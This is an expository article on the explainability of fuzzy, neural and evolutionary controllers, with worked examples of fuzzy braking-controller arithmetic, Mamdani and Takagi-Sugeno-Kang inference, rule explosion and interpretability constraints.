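# Explainability of computational intelligence systems: making fuzzy, neural and evolved controllers understandable to their users

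## What computational intelligence is and why its users ask for reasons

Computational intelligence (CI) is a branch of computer science and engineering that comprises fuzzy systems, neural networks and evolutionary computation. Engineers use these methods for tasks that are hard to describe exactly in mathematical terms, such as recognizing a face in a photograph, stopping a train smoothly or judging whether a borrower will repay. Some authors include other methods, but IEEE's *Computational Intelligence*, an overview by the engineers' professional association, gives these three as the field's foundations.

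Many CI systems work as controllers. A controller maps the measured state of a system to an action on it, written u = f(x), where x is the measurements and u is the action. In a thermostat, x is the room temperature and u switches the heating on or off. A washing machine may set the length of the rinse based on the weight of the load and the dirtiness of the water. The same description fits systems that decide about people. In a bank's credit system, x is the applicant's record and u is the decision to grant or refuse the loan. The thermostat's f is simple enough to state in a sentence, but CI methods supply an f where nobody can write down an exact formula. The three families of CI methods differ in where they get f.

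### Three sources of a controller

In a fuzzy system, f consists of IF-THEN rules written in words. The rules rely on fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. A value can belong partly to a fuzzy set, with a membership degree between 0 and 1. In *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, Hagras gives the example of an annual income of $150,000, which might belong to "low" with degree 0.3 and to "high" with degree 0.7. Words such as "low" and "high" are called linguistic terms, and fuzzy rules combine them. In Hagras's driving example, a driver slows down if the distance to the car ahead is low and the road is slightly slippery. The rule doesn't give the distance in metres because the fuzzy sets define the words numerically. The Namboku subway line in Sendai, Japan, which opened in 1987, was the first public railway to control the speed of its trains with fuzzy logic.

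A neural network contains no such rules. It consists of simple units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, apply a nonlinear function to the sum and pass the result on. These units descend from a mathematical model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Banks use such networks to detect fraud, and factories use them to regulate processes.

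Evolutionary computation searches for f, or for any other design that a computer can score. Its best-known form is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland formalised in 1975. A program generates a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps the better ones, recombines and randomly mutates them, and repeats the cycle. The candidates can be rule bases, network weights or physical shapes. NASA's *Evolved Antenna* describes an antenna for the ST5 spacecraft that a supercomputer produced after several days of such search. It met the mission's requirements very well, with a shape that most human antenna designers would never think of. The families can also be combined. For example, an evolutionary search can generate the rules of a fuzzy system, or neural network training methods can tune its fuzzy sets.

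### How the reasons get lost

A system is called a black box here if its user cannot follow the reasons for its output, and a glass box if the user can. The metaphor is a little misleading because it suggests concealment. An engineer can inspect every part of most CI systems, but that does not help the user understand them.

Fuzzy systems become harder to understand as they gain rules. Each rule makes sense when read alone, but several usually hold at once, each to some degree, and the output blends them. The number of rules can grow very fast as inputs are added. If a designer gives every input three linguistic terms and writes one rule for each combination, two inputs need nine rules and ten inputs need 59,049. Hagras argues that fuzzy systems are the most explainable of the main methods, but concedes that long rules and huge rule bases turn them into black boxes too.

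A neural network of any practical size is opaque because what it learns from examples is spread across all its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a reason. An engineer can accurately log every signal that passes through the network for a given input, but a loan applicant could not learn from that log why the network made its decision.

An evolved solution may be simple and still puzzle the person who has to rely on it, since nobody reasoned their way to the design. The program kept it because it scored better than the other candidates, so the true explanation of its shape is a history of scores that no one followed while the search ran. The user of an evolved antenna, for example, can check that it works without knowing why it has a particular bend.

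Whether a system is a "black box" therefore depends on the person trying to understand it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this in its definition, which considers separately whether a model may be a glass box for its developers, for experts in the field of application or for lay end users.

### The 2017 workshop and the DARPA programme

In September 2017, a small workshop on explainable computational intelligence (CI) met in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, during a conference on natural language generation, the branch of computing that produces text from data. In the preface to the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Explainable Computational Intelligence*, the organisers, Pereira-Fariña and Reed (2017), wrote that success had made CI systems more complex and that the typical user now "has to blindly trust in them". They aimed to turn black-box systems into glass-box ones, in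 which the end user can understand the reasons behind a decision. They gave the example of a patient whom a medical system advises to take a particular drug, and who needs to know why that drug is right for the disease.

Pereira-Fariña and Reed divide the work into three tasks. The first is to keep a system's inner structure as clear as possible for both engineers and users. They regard this as an established line of research in CI, called interpretability. Related conference sessions do go back to 2009, according to the organisers of a successor workshop in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Interactive Natural Language Technology*. Their own workshop therefore concentrated on the other two tasks. One is the explanation interface, the part of a system that puts computed reasons into a form people can understand, preferably ordinary language. The other is the psychology of explanation, where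 they call for a computational theory of explanation to bridge the gap between the logic of the machine and that of its users.

The phrases "explanation interface" and "psychology of explanation" had appeared a year earlier as headings in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. The call lists three challenges: producing more explainable models, designing the explanation interface, and understanding the psychological requirements for effective explanations. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the toolkit website XAITK. Eleven teams each worked on both models and interfaces, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019).

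The two divisions match less well than their headings suggest. The workshop organisers' first task concerns the structure of the system itself. DARPA's "explainable models" covered more, including model induction, which means experimenting with a finished system from outside and inferring a simpler, approximate model from its inputs and outputs. This leaves the original system as unreadable as before. The methods differed too. DARPA's subject was machine learning, and Hagras notes that fuzzy systems do not appear in the programme's chart of techniques, which places deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The chart is weak evidence for a trade-off, since Gunning and Aha call it notional. The 2016 call had asserted an inherent tension between performance and explainability, but they write only that there seems to be one.

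### Why a readable system is not yet an explained one

Suppose a bank judges loan applications with thirty fuzzy rules. One of them, close to an example of Hagras's, classifies an applicant as a good customer if she has a high income, owns a home and has lived at her present address for a long time. The system is interpretable, because an auditor can read all thirty rules in an afternoon, but it has no explanation interface. An applicant who is refused a loan gets only a letter of refusal, so she does not know which rules applied to her record, how strongly, or which of them decided the result. She would have to work that out herself even if the bank gave her a printout of the rules.

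Suppose the bank replaces the rules with a neural network and adds a program that writes courteous, readable letters. The applicant reads that eight months at her present address were too few. This reason may be false, and she cannot tell from the letter whether the program drew it from the network's computation or from a stock of reasons that applicants tend to accept. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) use "justification" for an account of why a decision is correct that gives no information about how the system reached it. They point out that a program can produce justifications even for a system that nobody can interpret. A good interface therefore cannot make up for an unreadable system unless something connects the explanations it presents to how the system reaches its decisions.

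Early symbolic AI programs reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them. Rosenfeld and Richardson observe that these traces required a reader with the designer's technical knowledge, and judge them better suited to debugging than to other uses. Gunning and Aha similarly conclude that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation for its users.

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

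Authors disagree about what to call these two achievements. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and academia treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, though 10 linked interpretability to the model's internals. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes the two words but then uses them loosely as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds the terminology still inconsistent and attributes this to intuitions that differ between disciplines.

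Writers who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reserves "interpretable" for transparent models and "explainable" for opaque ones that a second, approximate model explains afterwards. By that definition, a readable rule base with an excellent interface would not count as explainable AI, which seems perverse when the user is the one asking for reasons. Rosenfeld and Richardson come closer to what users need. They define explainability as the human user's ability to understand the system's logic, and an interpretation as a representation of that logic that helps the user understand it. Their formula is E = I(L(R × F, T)), where L is the learning algorithm, R the records it was trained on, F their features, T the target labels, I the interpretation and E the resulting explanation. The formula has no term for the user, although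 they say that two users may get different explanations from the same interpretation.

From here on, interpretability means how readable a system's inner structure is. Explainability means the ability of a system and its interface to give users reasons they can follow. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) cites a similar distinction between an "interpretable model", whose inner workings must be readable, and an "interpretable representation", which is what the end user sees of any kind of model.

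### Kinds of explanation and kinds of user

A global explanation covers a system's whole behaviour, as the bank's complete rule base does. A local explanation covers one output, as do the two or three rules that decided this applicant's case. Hagras relays a warning that an explanation may match the system closely around a single case and fail elsewhere, because a feature that matters greatly overall may not matter in that case, and vice versa.

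A second distinction is where the explanation comes from. A built-in explanation uses the parts that compute the output, as when an interface reports which fuzzy rules held. An after-the-fact, or post hoc, explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished system, such as fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that people read in place of the original. Its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the system does, then has to be checked. The two distinctions are independent, so a surrogate may imitate a network for all inputs or only for those close to one applicant's. The explanation may also come from a separate machine. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, imagine a smart coffee machine whose behaviour a phone app explains, and for this reason they define the explaining system and the explained system separately.

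Consumers, maintenance workers and software developers all deal with the coffee machine, and an explanation that suits one group can be useless to another. Gunning and Aha list the questions a user may want to ask a system: why it did that, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. An engineer cares most about how to correct an error and can use a technical trace to find out. An operator deciding whether to give the machine another task most needs to know when it fails.

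A person affected by a decision usually asks about one case, and often asks whether the decision was fair. A full trace of a network's signals may be true but irrelevant to the rejected job applicant whom Baum, Köhl and Schmidt describe in a paper at the 2017 workshop. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the end user as an expert in the domain of application but not in machine learning, and does not require explanations to adapt to that user's level of expertise. An intelligence analyst fits this description, but the job applicant and the patient in the workshop's preface do not. An explanation that satisfies the patient's doctor may still give her no reason she can follow.

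## How a fuzzy controller computes its output

A fuzzy controller uses a short calculation to turn rules written as sentences into a number, such as a brake pressure or a valve position. It converts its measurements into membership degrees, works out how far each rule holds, combines the rules and produces one action. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) assigns these steps to separate components, alongside a knowledge base that stores the rules and the fuzzy sets. Understanding why the controller acted as it did requires knowing the calculation as well as the rules, because the same rules can produce quite different actions depending on how the designer combines them.

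### Zadeh's sets and a steam engine

In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) called a membership degree a "grade". One of his examples is the set of numbers much greater than 1, to which 5 might belong with grade 0.01, 10 with grade 0.2, 100 with grade 0.95 and 500 with grade 1. He called such a description precise but subjective. Someone has to choose the grades, but once chosen they define the set exactly. He also defined the logical operations so that "not A" has the grade 1 minus the grade of A, "A and B" has the smaller of the two grades, and "A or B" has the larger.

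Zadeh insisted that a fuzzy set is not statistical in any way. If 10 belongs to the set of numbers much greater than 1 to degree 0.2, this does not mean there is a 20% chance that 10 is much greater than 1. Hagras nevertheless suggests reading a degree as a poll result, so that an income is "high" to degree 0.7 if 7 out of 10 people would call it high. Lay users will find this easier to grasp, but it is true only if the system's designer took the degrees from such a poll.

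In the early 1970s Ebrahim Mamdani, an engineer at Queen Mary College in London, and his doctoral student Assilian built the first fuzzy controller while studying machine learning on a small, real steam engine. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, recount that the program could not learn to control the engine from scratch before the engine ran out of water, so Mamdani and Assilian gave it a starting strategy. They took control rules stated in words and used Zadeh's fuzzy sets to turn them into a program. One rule is roughly that if the pressure is far above its target and is not already falling at a medium or high rate, the heat should drop by a large amount.

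The starting strategy compared favourably with a carefully tuned PID controller, the standard industrial type, which acts on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. According to Gaines and Shaw, the learning program then found only worse strategies. Mamdani and Assilian described the result as "far better than expected" in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999). In *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant*, Mamdani (1974) describes the program as a rule interpreter that ran while the engine was running. The machine therefore executed the same rules that a person could read, which makes a built-in explanation possible.

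An industrial trial soon afterwards had more modest results. *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976) includes a report by Carter and Hague of British Steel, who tried a fuzzy controller at a sinter plant in autumn 1975. The controller added water to an iron-ore mix to keep it permeable to air. It reduced the standard deviation of the permeability by 40% compared with manual control. The plant's existing two-term controller achieved a 33% reduction in a similar run and 20% to 40% in general, so the two performed about equally well.

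A later run of the fuzzy controller achieved only 23%. When Carter and Hague halved the scale of its control set, the figure rose to 38%, and when they doubled the scale, the control stopped working. Such changes do not alter the wording of the rules, so someone who read only the words could not have told a good controller from a useless one.

### Membership degrees and firing strengths

In an invented example, a braking controller measures the gap d to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. Between 10 and 50 metres, a gap is "short" to degree (50 − d)/40 and "long" to degree 1 minus that. Between 0 and 10 m/s, a closing speed is "fast" to degree v/10 and "slow" to degree 1 minus that. At d = 20 and v = 6, the gap is short to degree 0.75 and long to degree 0.25, while the closing speed is fast to degree 0.6 and slow to degree 0.4.

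The controller has four rules, one for each combination of terms. The degree to which a rule's IF part holds is its firing strength, and to compute it the designer has to choose an arithmetic for "and". TU Delft's *Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, a set of lecture notes, lists Zadeh's minimum and the ordinary product among the common choices. They give these strengths:

| IF part | Brake | Strength by minimum | Strength by product |
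|---|---|---|---|
| gap short and closing fast | 90% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| gap short and closing slow | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| gap long and closing fast | 30% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| gap long and closing slow | 0% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

All four rules apply at the same time, including the two for a long gap, which can surprise a user who expects only one to apply.

The minimum makes each rule's strength easy to explain. "Short and fast" holds to degree 0.6 because the closing speed is fast to degree 0.6, and the exact gap doesn't matter as long as it is short to a higher degree. With the product, the strength always depends on both measurements. Gaines and Shaw argue that a logic is suited to explanation only if the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts and the logic does not accumulate evidence. They credit fuzzy logic with both properties. This is fair for a single rule,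 but the controller does accumulate evidence when it merges four rules into one brake setting.

The advantage of the product is that the four strengths add up to 1, because "short" and "long" always add up to 1 and so do "fast" and "slow". The product strengths can therefore be used directly as shares, unlike the minimum strengths, which add up to 1.5. *Towards Transparent Control of Large and Complex Systems* (Zhang, Knoll and Renners, 2000) uses fuzzy controllers built from sets whose degrees sum to 1 in this way.

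### Mamdani's form: merging fuzzy outputs

In the form named after Mamdani, the THEN part of a rule is a fuzzy set too. The braking rules would then end in words such as "hard", "moderate", "light" and "none". TU Delft sets out the inference in three steps, where βᵢ is the firing strength of rule i, μ stands for a membership degree and Bᵢ is the rule's output set:

1. Compute the strength of each rule: βᵢ = min(μᵢ₁(x₁), μᵢ₂(x₂), …).
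2. Cut off each output set at the strength of its rule: μ′ᵢ(y) = min(βᵢ, μ_Bᵢ(y)).
3. Merge the cut sets by taking the largest degree at every point: μ′(y) = maxᵢ μ′ᵢ(y).

The result is a fuzzy set over all possible brake settings. Defuzzification turns it into one number, most often by finding its centre of gravity, y′ = Σ μ′(yⱼ)yⱼ / Σ μ′(yⱼ), where the yⱼ are points spread over the output range.

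For the braking controller, we can assume that each output set peaks at its rule's figure in the table and falls to zero 20 points on either side. On a grid of brake settings 10 points apart, the merged set has degree 0.25 from 0% to 20%, 0.4 from 30% to 50%, 0 at 60% and 70%, 0.5 at 80%, 0.6 at 90% and 0.5 at 100%. Its centre of gravity is 56.2%.

Another common method, the mean of maxima, takes the middle of the region where the merged set is highest, which here gives 90%. With the same rules, sets and measurements, the choice of method therefore changes the braking from a little over half to almost full. The mean of maxima is easier to explain because a single rule does determine the output, so an interface can truthfully name that rule. The drawback, as TU Delft points out, is that the output moves in steps. When the closing speed drops below 5 m/s, the braking would change instantly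 from 90% to 40%, which passengers would dislike.

The centre of gravity avoids the jump but makes it hard to say what each rule contributed. The "light" and "moderate" sets overlap, and the maximum keeps only the higher degree, so "moderate" covers most of "light" in the merged set. The rule for light braking affects the merged set only at 20%. Removing the rule would move the output to 58.9%, but there is no obvious way to say how many points it contributed.

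### The Takagi-Sugeno-Kang form: averaging numbers

The alternative is to put numbers in the THEN part. Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, kept a fuzzy region of the inputs as the IF part but made the THEN part a linear formula. They applied the method to a water-cleaning process and a steel-making converter. Engineers now usually call the form Takagi-Sugeno-Kang, or TSK. Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019), in *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems*, write its rules as

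IF x₁ is Aᵢ₁ and … and xₚ is Aᵢₚ THEN yᵢ = cᵢ₀ + cᵢ₁x₁ + … + cᵢₚxₚ

where the c's are constants. The output is the average of the rules' results, weighted by their firing strengths:

y = Σ βᵢyᵢ / Σ βᵢ

No defuzzification in Mamdani's sense remains, since the formula already yields a number. In the simplest case each formula shrinks to its constant cᵢ₀. Kober and Babuška (2018), in *Lecture 2*, of a Delft course on control, call this the singleton model. The braking controller as the table states it is of this kind, and with product strengths its output is

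0.45 × 90 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.10 × 0 = 40.5 + 12 + 4.5 + 0 = 57

so the brake goes to 57%. With minimum strengths the same average would give 51.7%.

Ojha and colleagues repeat the common view that Mamdani systems are easier to interpret and TSK systems are more accurate. The textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* also calls the TSK form less intuitive, although it treats Mamdani systems as special cases of it. Mamdani rules are easier to read, since "brake hard" is plainer than a formula, but their advantage is less clear when someone asks about an output. A TSK system with constants in its THEN parts splits the 57 points exactly among its rules, which a Mamdani system cannot do.

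### What can be given as the reason

An interface could explain the 57% braking by citing the rule that contributed most. "Short and fast" supplies 40.5 of the 57 points, or 71%, so it would be true to report that the vehicle braked mainly because the gap was short and closing fast. But that rule specifies 90% braking, and a driver who looked it up might fairly ask why the brake stopped at 57%. That figure appears in none of the four rules because it is the average of their outputs.

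The points also don't show how much the output would change if a rule were removed. "Long and slow" contributes 0, so a list of contributions would put it last or omit it. Yet it holds to degree 0.10, and without it the average would be 57/0.9, or 63.3%, so the rule lowers the brake output by more than six points. Removing the leading rule would lower the output to 30%, a drop of 27 points rather than the 40.5 it contributes.

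The leading rule can differ depending on whether rules are ranked by firing strength or by their contribution to the output. If the closing speed falls to 4 m/s while the gap stays at 20 metres, the controller sets the brake to 48%. "Short and slow" then has the highest firing strength, 0.45 against 0.30 for "short and fast", but "short and fast" still contributes more of the braking, 27 percentage points against 18. An interface that showed the driver only the leading rule would therefore describe the vehicle as closing slowly under the first ranking and closing fast under the second, although both calculations are correct.

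A breakdown by measurement is possible as well. Multiplying out the average gives

brake = 40 × short + 30 × fast + 20 × short × fast

which at d = 20 and v = 6 comes to 30 + 18 + 9. Measured against a long gap and no closing speed, the short gap accounts for 30 points, the closing speed for 18, and the two together for another 9. Drivers may well prefer this version, as it refers to the road and not to the rule base. It is no more and no less true than the breakdown by rule.

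Hagras argues in *Towards True Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Real World Applications* that people weigh rules for and against a decision rather than relying on a single rule. On that view, the best short answer for the driver would be that the short gap and high closing speed called for hard braking, but the controller braked less hard because neither was extreme. This summarizes the four rules faithfully, though a similar summary of forty rules would be harder to write.

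### Where reading the rules misleads

Averaging can also produce an action that no rule supports. A robot facing an obstacle might have one rule that steers 30 degrees left and another that steers 30 degrees right. If both fire equally, the average is straight ahead, into the obstacle. Each rule is sensible and easy to read, but a person who checked them one at a time would not foresee the collision.

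A subtler example from TU Delft is an electric motor with strong friction. Under the first two rules, zero input gives zero current and a large input gives a large current, so the current rises with the input. A low current would waste energy because it cannot overcome the friction, so the designer adds an exception: if the input is small, the current is not small. With Mamdani inference and the centre-of-gravity method, this exception changes the whole curve, even near zero where it was not meant to apply, and the controller still sends low currents. The exception does work with a different inference method that treats the rules as logical implications, but this method needs more computation and its requirements are hard to meet with many inputs. Both controllers use the same three rules, so an auditor could not tell from the rules alone which one was running the motor.

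Another problem is that linear formulas in the THEN part can mislead readers. Suppose the leading braking rule ended in "brake = 60 + 5v" instead of 90. At v = 6 it gives 90, and so does "brake = 120 − 5v". If an engineer fits the rule to recorded data in which v hardly strays from 6, the engineer cannot tell from the data which formula is right. The controller would behave almost identically with either in that range, but a reader would conclude from the first that the vehicle brakes harder as it closes faster, and from the second that it brakes less.

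*On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models* (Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith, 2000) examines TSK models that engineers fit to measurements of dynamic systems. The usual fitting method minimises the error of the model's overall predictions. It can do this even when individual formulas poorly describe how the system behaves in the regions they are supposed to cover. The risk is greatest where the system is changing rapidly, because the constant in the formula dominates there and the other coefficients can vary widely with little effect on the fit.

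A correct formula can also mislead. Johansen and colleagues use the example of a swinging pendulum, in a region where the local formula has a mathematical property that engineers normally read as a sign of instability. They compared three swings with slightly different starting speeds. All three separated at first, but two later converged and came to rest in the same position, while the third went over the other way. The local formula did not indicate how each swing would end.

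TSK models can avoid this problem. Johansen and colleagues prove that, with enough well-placed rules, a model can be accurate overall and have formulas that correctly describe the local behaviour. Doing both requires constraints on the fitting and well-chosen experiments, and a user cannot tell from the finished rules whether anyone did this.

### Millions of rules

The braking controller is easy to follow because it has two inputs with two terms each. A full rule base has K = N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₚ rules, where Nᵢ is the number of terms for input i. With three terms on each of 14 inputs, there are 4,782,969 rules, which would take about eighteen months to read nonstop at ten seconds per rule.

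Even a single output can be hard to explain, although most of the rules do not fire. If neighbouring terms overlap, each measurement can belong to two terms at once, and up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules may fire together. The leading rule then explains very little. Even if all 14 of its conditions held to degree 0.75, multiplying them would give it a strength of only 0.018. In a controller whose strengths sum to 1, it would carry less than 2% of the weight, compared with 45% for the leading rule in the braking controller. Ojha and colleagues list the loss of reasons for outputs among the drawbacks of what they call rule explosion, along with the added storage and computing time.

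Designers can limit the number of rules in several ways. TSK systems often need fewer rules, as Johansen and colleagues note, because each formula captures more of the relationship between inputs and output, but the formulas are harder to read. Designers can also leave conditions out. Hagras describes rule bases, found by evolutionary search, in which each rule has only three to six conditions even when the system has thousands of inputs. Such a small rule base doesn't cover every case, so when a case matches no rule, the system classifies it by its similarity to the existing rules. If a bank's interface then gave the most similar rule as the reason for a decision, it would cite at least one condition that the applicant doesn't meet.

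### Hierarchical rule bases and what they hide

A hierarchical fuzzy system splits one large rule base into several small ones and feeds the output of one into the next. TU Delft gives the example of three inputs with five terms each, which need 125 rules in a single rule base. If one rule base handles two of the inputs and a second combines its result with the third input, each needs 25 rules, for a total of 50. The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs. A chain of 13 two-input rule bases could handle the 14 inputs above with 117 rules, provided every intermediate result also has three terms.

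Ojha and colleagues trace the idea to work by Raju and others in 1991 and describe several layouts. In a cascade, each small rule base takes the previous one's result and a new input. In a tree, several rule bases process separate groups of inputs, and another merges their results. In 2004, Hagras used a layered design for a mobile robot, with simple behaviours at the bottom and a rule base at the top that coordinated them. The robot's layered design suits explanation well because its parts correspond to actions an observer can see.

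Other divisions are harder to put into words. Suppose the braking controller gains a third input, the slipperiness of the road. The existing four rules could compute an "urgency" from the gap and the closing speed, and a new rule base could combine urgency with slipperiness to set the brake. A driver might accept "urgency was high and the road was slippery" as a reason, until she asked what made it urgent. The urgency is 57 when the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed 6 m/s, but also when the gap is 10 metres and the closing speed 3.4 m/s. On equally slippery roads, the new rule base must therefore treat the two cases alike, even if an experienced driver on ice would not. Ojha and colleagues mention the more general limit that some functions cannot be split into such parts at all.

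An intermediate result such as "urgency" has a name, but one that combines, say, tyre temperature with the time of day might not match any concept a driver has a word for. The driver could read rules about it but would not understand what they meant. A 2006 review that Ojha and colleagues cite found that researchers had done little to understand these intermediate variables. The problem gets worse when a search program, rather than an engineer, selects which inputs to combine, as in a method that Ojha and others published in 2018.

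According to Ojha and colleagues, a hierarchy is easier to interpret if the output of each small rule base moves in a consistent direction as its inputs change. The braking rules have this property, since neither a shorter gap nor a higher closing speed ever lowers the urgency. If the next rule base never reduces braking when urgency rises, an interface can show the driver that a shorter gap never means less braking, without mentioning urgency. It still could not show her how many of the points came from the gap, because the later rules rescale the output of the earlier ones.

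## When a fuzzy rule base can be read, and how that is measured

A rule such as "if the gap is short and closing fast, brake at 90%" looks equally readable whatever fuzzy set the controller uses for "short", because the driver sees only the word. If a designer or a training program has attached the word to an unsuitable set, the rule is false as the driver understands it, and its wording gives her no reason to doubt it.

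For this reason, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, distinguish two levels of a fuzzy system. The upper level holds the rules and their words. The lower level holds the membership functions (the curves that give each value its membership degree) and the arithmetic for "and". In principle, a designer can attach any word to any set, as long as the same word always stands for the same set.

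Until about 1990, this freedom did little harm because experts wrote most rule bases by hand and chose the sets to fit their own words. In the 1990s, according to Alonso and colleagues, researchers turned to programs that extract rules and sets from data. The resulting models were accurate but had extremely complicated rules, and some researchers began to argue that fuzzy models are not inherently readable. Fumanal-Idocin (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, writes that readers need both sensible sets and small rule bases, and that many programs for extracting fuzzy rules still guarantee neither.

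### Michalski's postulate and semantic co-intension

In 1983, the machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski proposed a standard for descriptions that programs learn from data, though he did not have fuzzy sets in mind. His comprehensibility postulate requires these descriptions to be symbolic and "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" of the same things. Each component should be a single chunk of information that a person can interpret directly in natural language, and the description should relate numerical and qualitative concepts to each other. A rule base made up of short rules can still fail this standard if no expert would have divided up the problem that way.

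Alonso and Mencar, in *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems*, base their definition of interpretability on the semantic half of the postulate. A word in a rule has an explicit meaning, its fuzzy set, and an implicit meaning, what a reader takes it to mean. They count a model as interpretable if the two meanings match closely, and they call this match "semantic co-intension". The term comes from Zadeh, who called a model co-intensive if its input-output relation is nearly the same as that of the thing it models.

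Co-intension depends on the reader. In the braking controller, a gap of 40 metres is "short" to degree 0.25. A driver used to motorways may call that short without hesitation, while one used to city traffic may call it long. The most direct way to find out what people mean by a word is to ask them. *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Balazs and Kóczy interviewed people about what they meant by "hot".

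It may still not be enough for words to mean the same thing in the model as they do to the reader. *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* ties the meaning of words to the part of the world that the system deals with, and notes that earlier work concentrated on the relation between model and user. The difference matters if, for example, a controller's definition of "slippery" matches the driver's but does not fit the road.

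### Breaking the braking controller

The braking controller shows how far its words and its behaviour can come apart. Suppose someone takes the version with product strengths and flattens "short" and "long" until they nearly coincide. Between 10 and 50 metres, "short" now falls only from 0.55 to 0.45, instead of from 1 to 0, while "long" rises from 0.45 to 0.55. To compensate, the same person changes the brake settings in the rules:

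| IF part | Original brake | Brake after flattening |
|---|---|---|
| gap short and closing fast | 90% | 360% |
| gap short and closing slow | 40% | 220% |
| gap long and closing fast | 30% | −240% |
| gap long and closing slow | 0% | −180% |

At a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the gap is now short to degree 0.525 and long to degree 0.475. The output is

0.315 × 360 + 0.21 × 220 − 0.285 × 240 − 0.19 × 180 = 57

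which is the same 57% as before. The two controllers agree at every gap from 10 to 50 metres and every closing speed up to 10 m/s, because the stretched settings exactly undo the flattening of the sets.

However, the rules' labels no longer describe the values accurately. A gap of 50 metres is "short" to almost the same degree as a gap of 10 metres. The rule for a long gap that is closing fast gives a brake setting of −240%, which no vehicle can carry out.

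An auditor would notice such figures, but milder changes are harder to spot. If "short" falls from 0.75 to 0.25 instead, the four settings that preserve the output are 120%, 60%, 0% and −20%. The third rule then reads "if the gap is long and closing fast, brake at 0%", which sounds reasonable, but the vehicle still brakes at 30% at 50 metres and 10 m/s.

A training program that only minimises the error between the output and recorded braking would score all three versions equally. The version it produced would depend on where it started and how it searched.

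### Constraints on sets and rules

Researchers have proposed many constraints to rule out such sets. Mencar and Fanelli surveyed them in *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation* (2008) and found no agreement on which ones designers should adopt. The table below lists common ones, using definitions from Alonso and colleagues and from *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* by Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011). In the table, μᵢ(x) is the degree to which x belongs to term i, and the last two columns compare the original controller with the one whose "short" runs from 0.55 to 0.45.

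| Constraint | Condition | Original | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normality | each term has some x with μᵢ(x) = 1 | met | broken |
| Coverage | for every x, some μᵢ(x) ≥ 0.5 | met | met |
| Distinguishability | any two sets overlap little | overlap 0.33 | overlap 0.90 |
| Ordering | the sets peak in the order of their words | met | met |
| Sum to one | μ₁(x) + μ₂(x) + … = 1 for every x | met | met |
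| Few terms | at most nine per input, usually three to five | 2 | 2 |
| Few, short rules | few rules, few conditions in each | 4 rules, 8 conditions | the same |
| Consistency | rules with similar IF parts have similar THEN parts | met | broken |

Five of the eight conditions do not detect the damage. Normality does, because no gap is fully "short" any more, so the word has lost its clear examples. Distinguishability does too, because flattening raises the overlap between the two sets from a third to nine tenths. The overlap in the table is the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together.

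Distinguishability conflicts with coverage. If a designer moves two sets far enough apart that they can't be confused, neither covers the values between them well. Alonso and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which neighbouring sets cross where both have degree 0.5. The original "short" and "long" sets cross this way at 30 metres, but so do the flattened ones, so the crossing point alone guarantees little.

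The flattened rules pass a consistency check if the auditor compares their words, since "short and fast" differs from "long and fast". They fail if she compares the fuzzy sets, because the two IF parts are almost identical but one rule sets the brake at 360% and the other at −240%.

Rules written by a person can also be inconsistent. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) reproduces eight rules in which a textile-dyeing expert relates colour yield, the strength of the colour, to temperature, time and dye concentration. One rule gives a high yield for medium temperature and high concentration. Another gives a medium yield for the same conditions when the time is low, so the two rules contradict each other in that case. No rule covers medium temperature with low concentration. The rule base is small and plain enough for a careful reader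 to find both the contradiction and the gap in a few minutes.

A further criterion, completeness, concerns gaps. Alonso and colleagues ask that for every input at least one rule should fire with a strength above a threshold, usually 0.5, because otherwise the output is hard to justify by pointing to a rule. At 20 metres and 6 m/s, the braking controller's strongest rule has strength 0.60 if "and" is the minimum, but only 0.45 if it is the product. The same rules with the same fuzzy sets therefore pass or fail the criterion depending on how "and" is computed, which the reader doesn't see.

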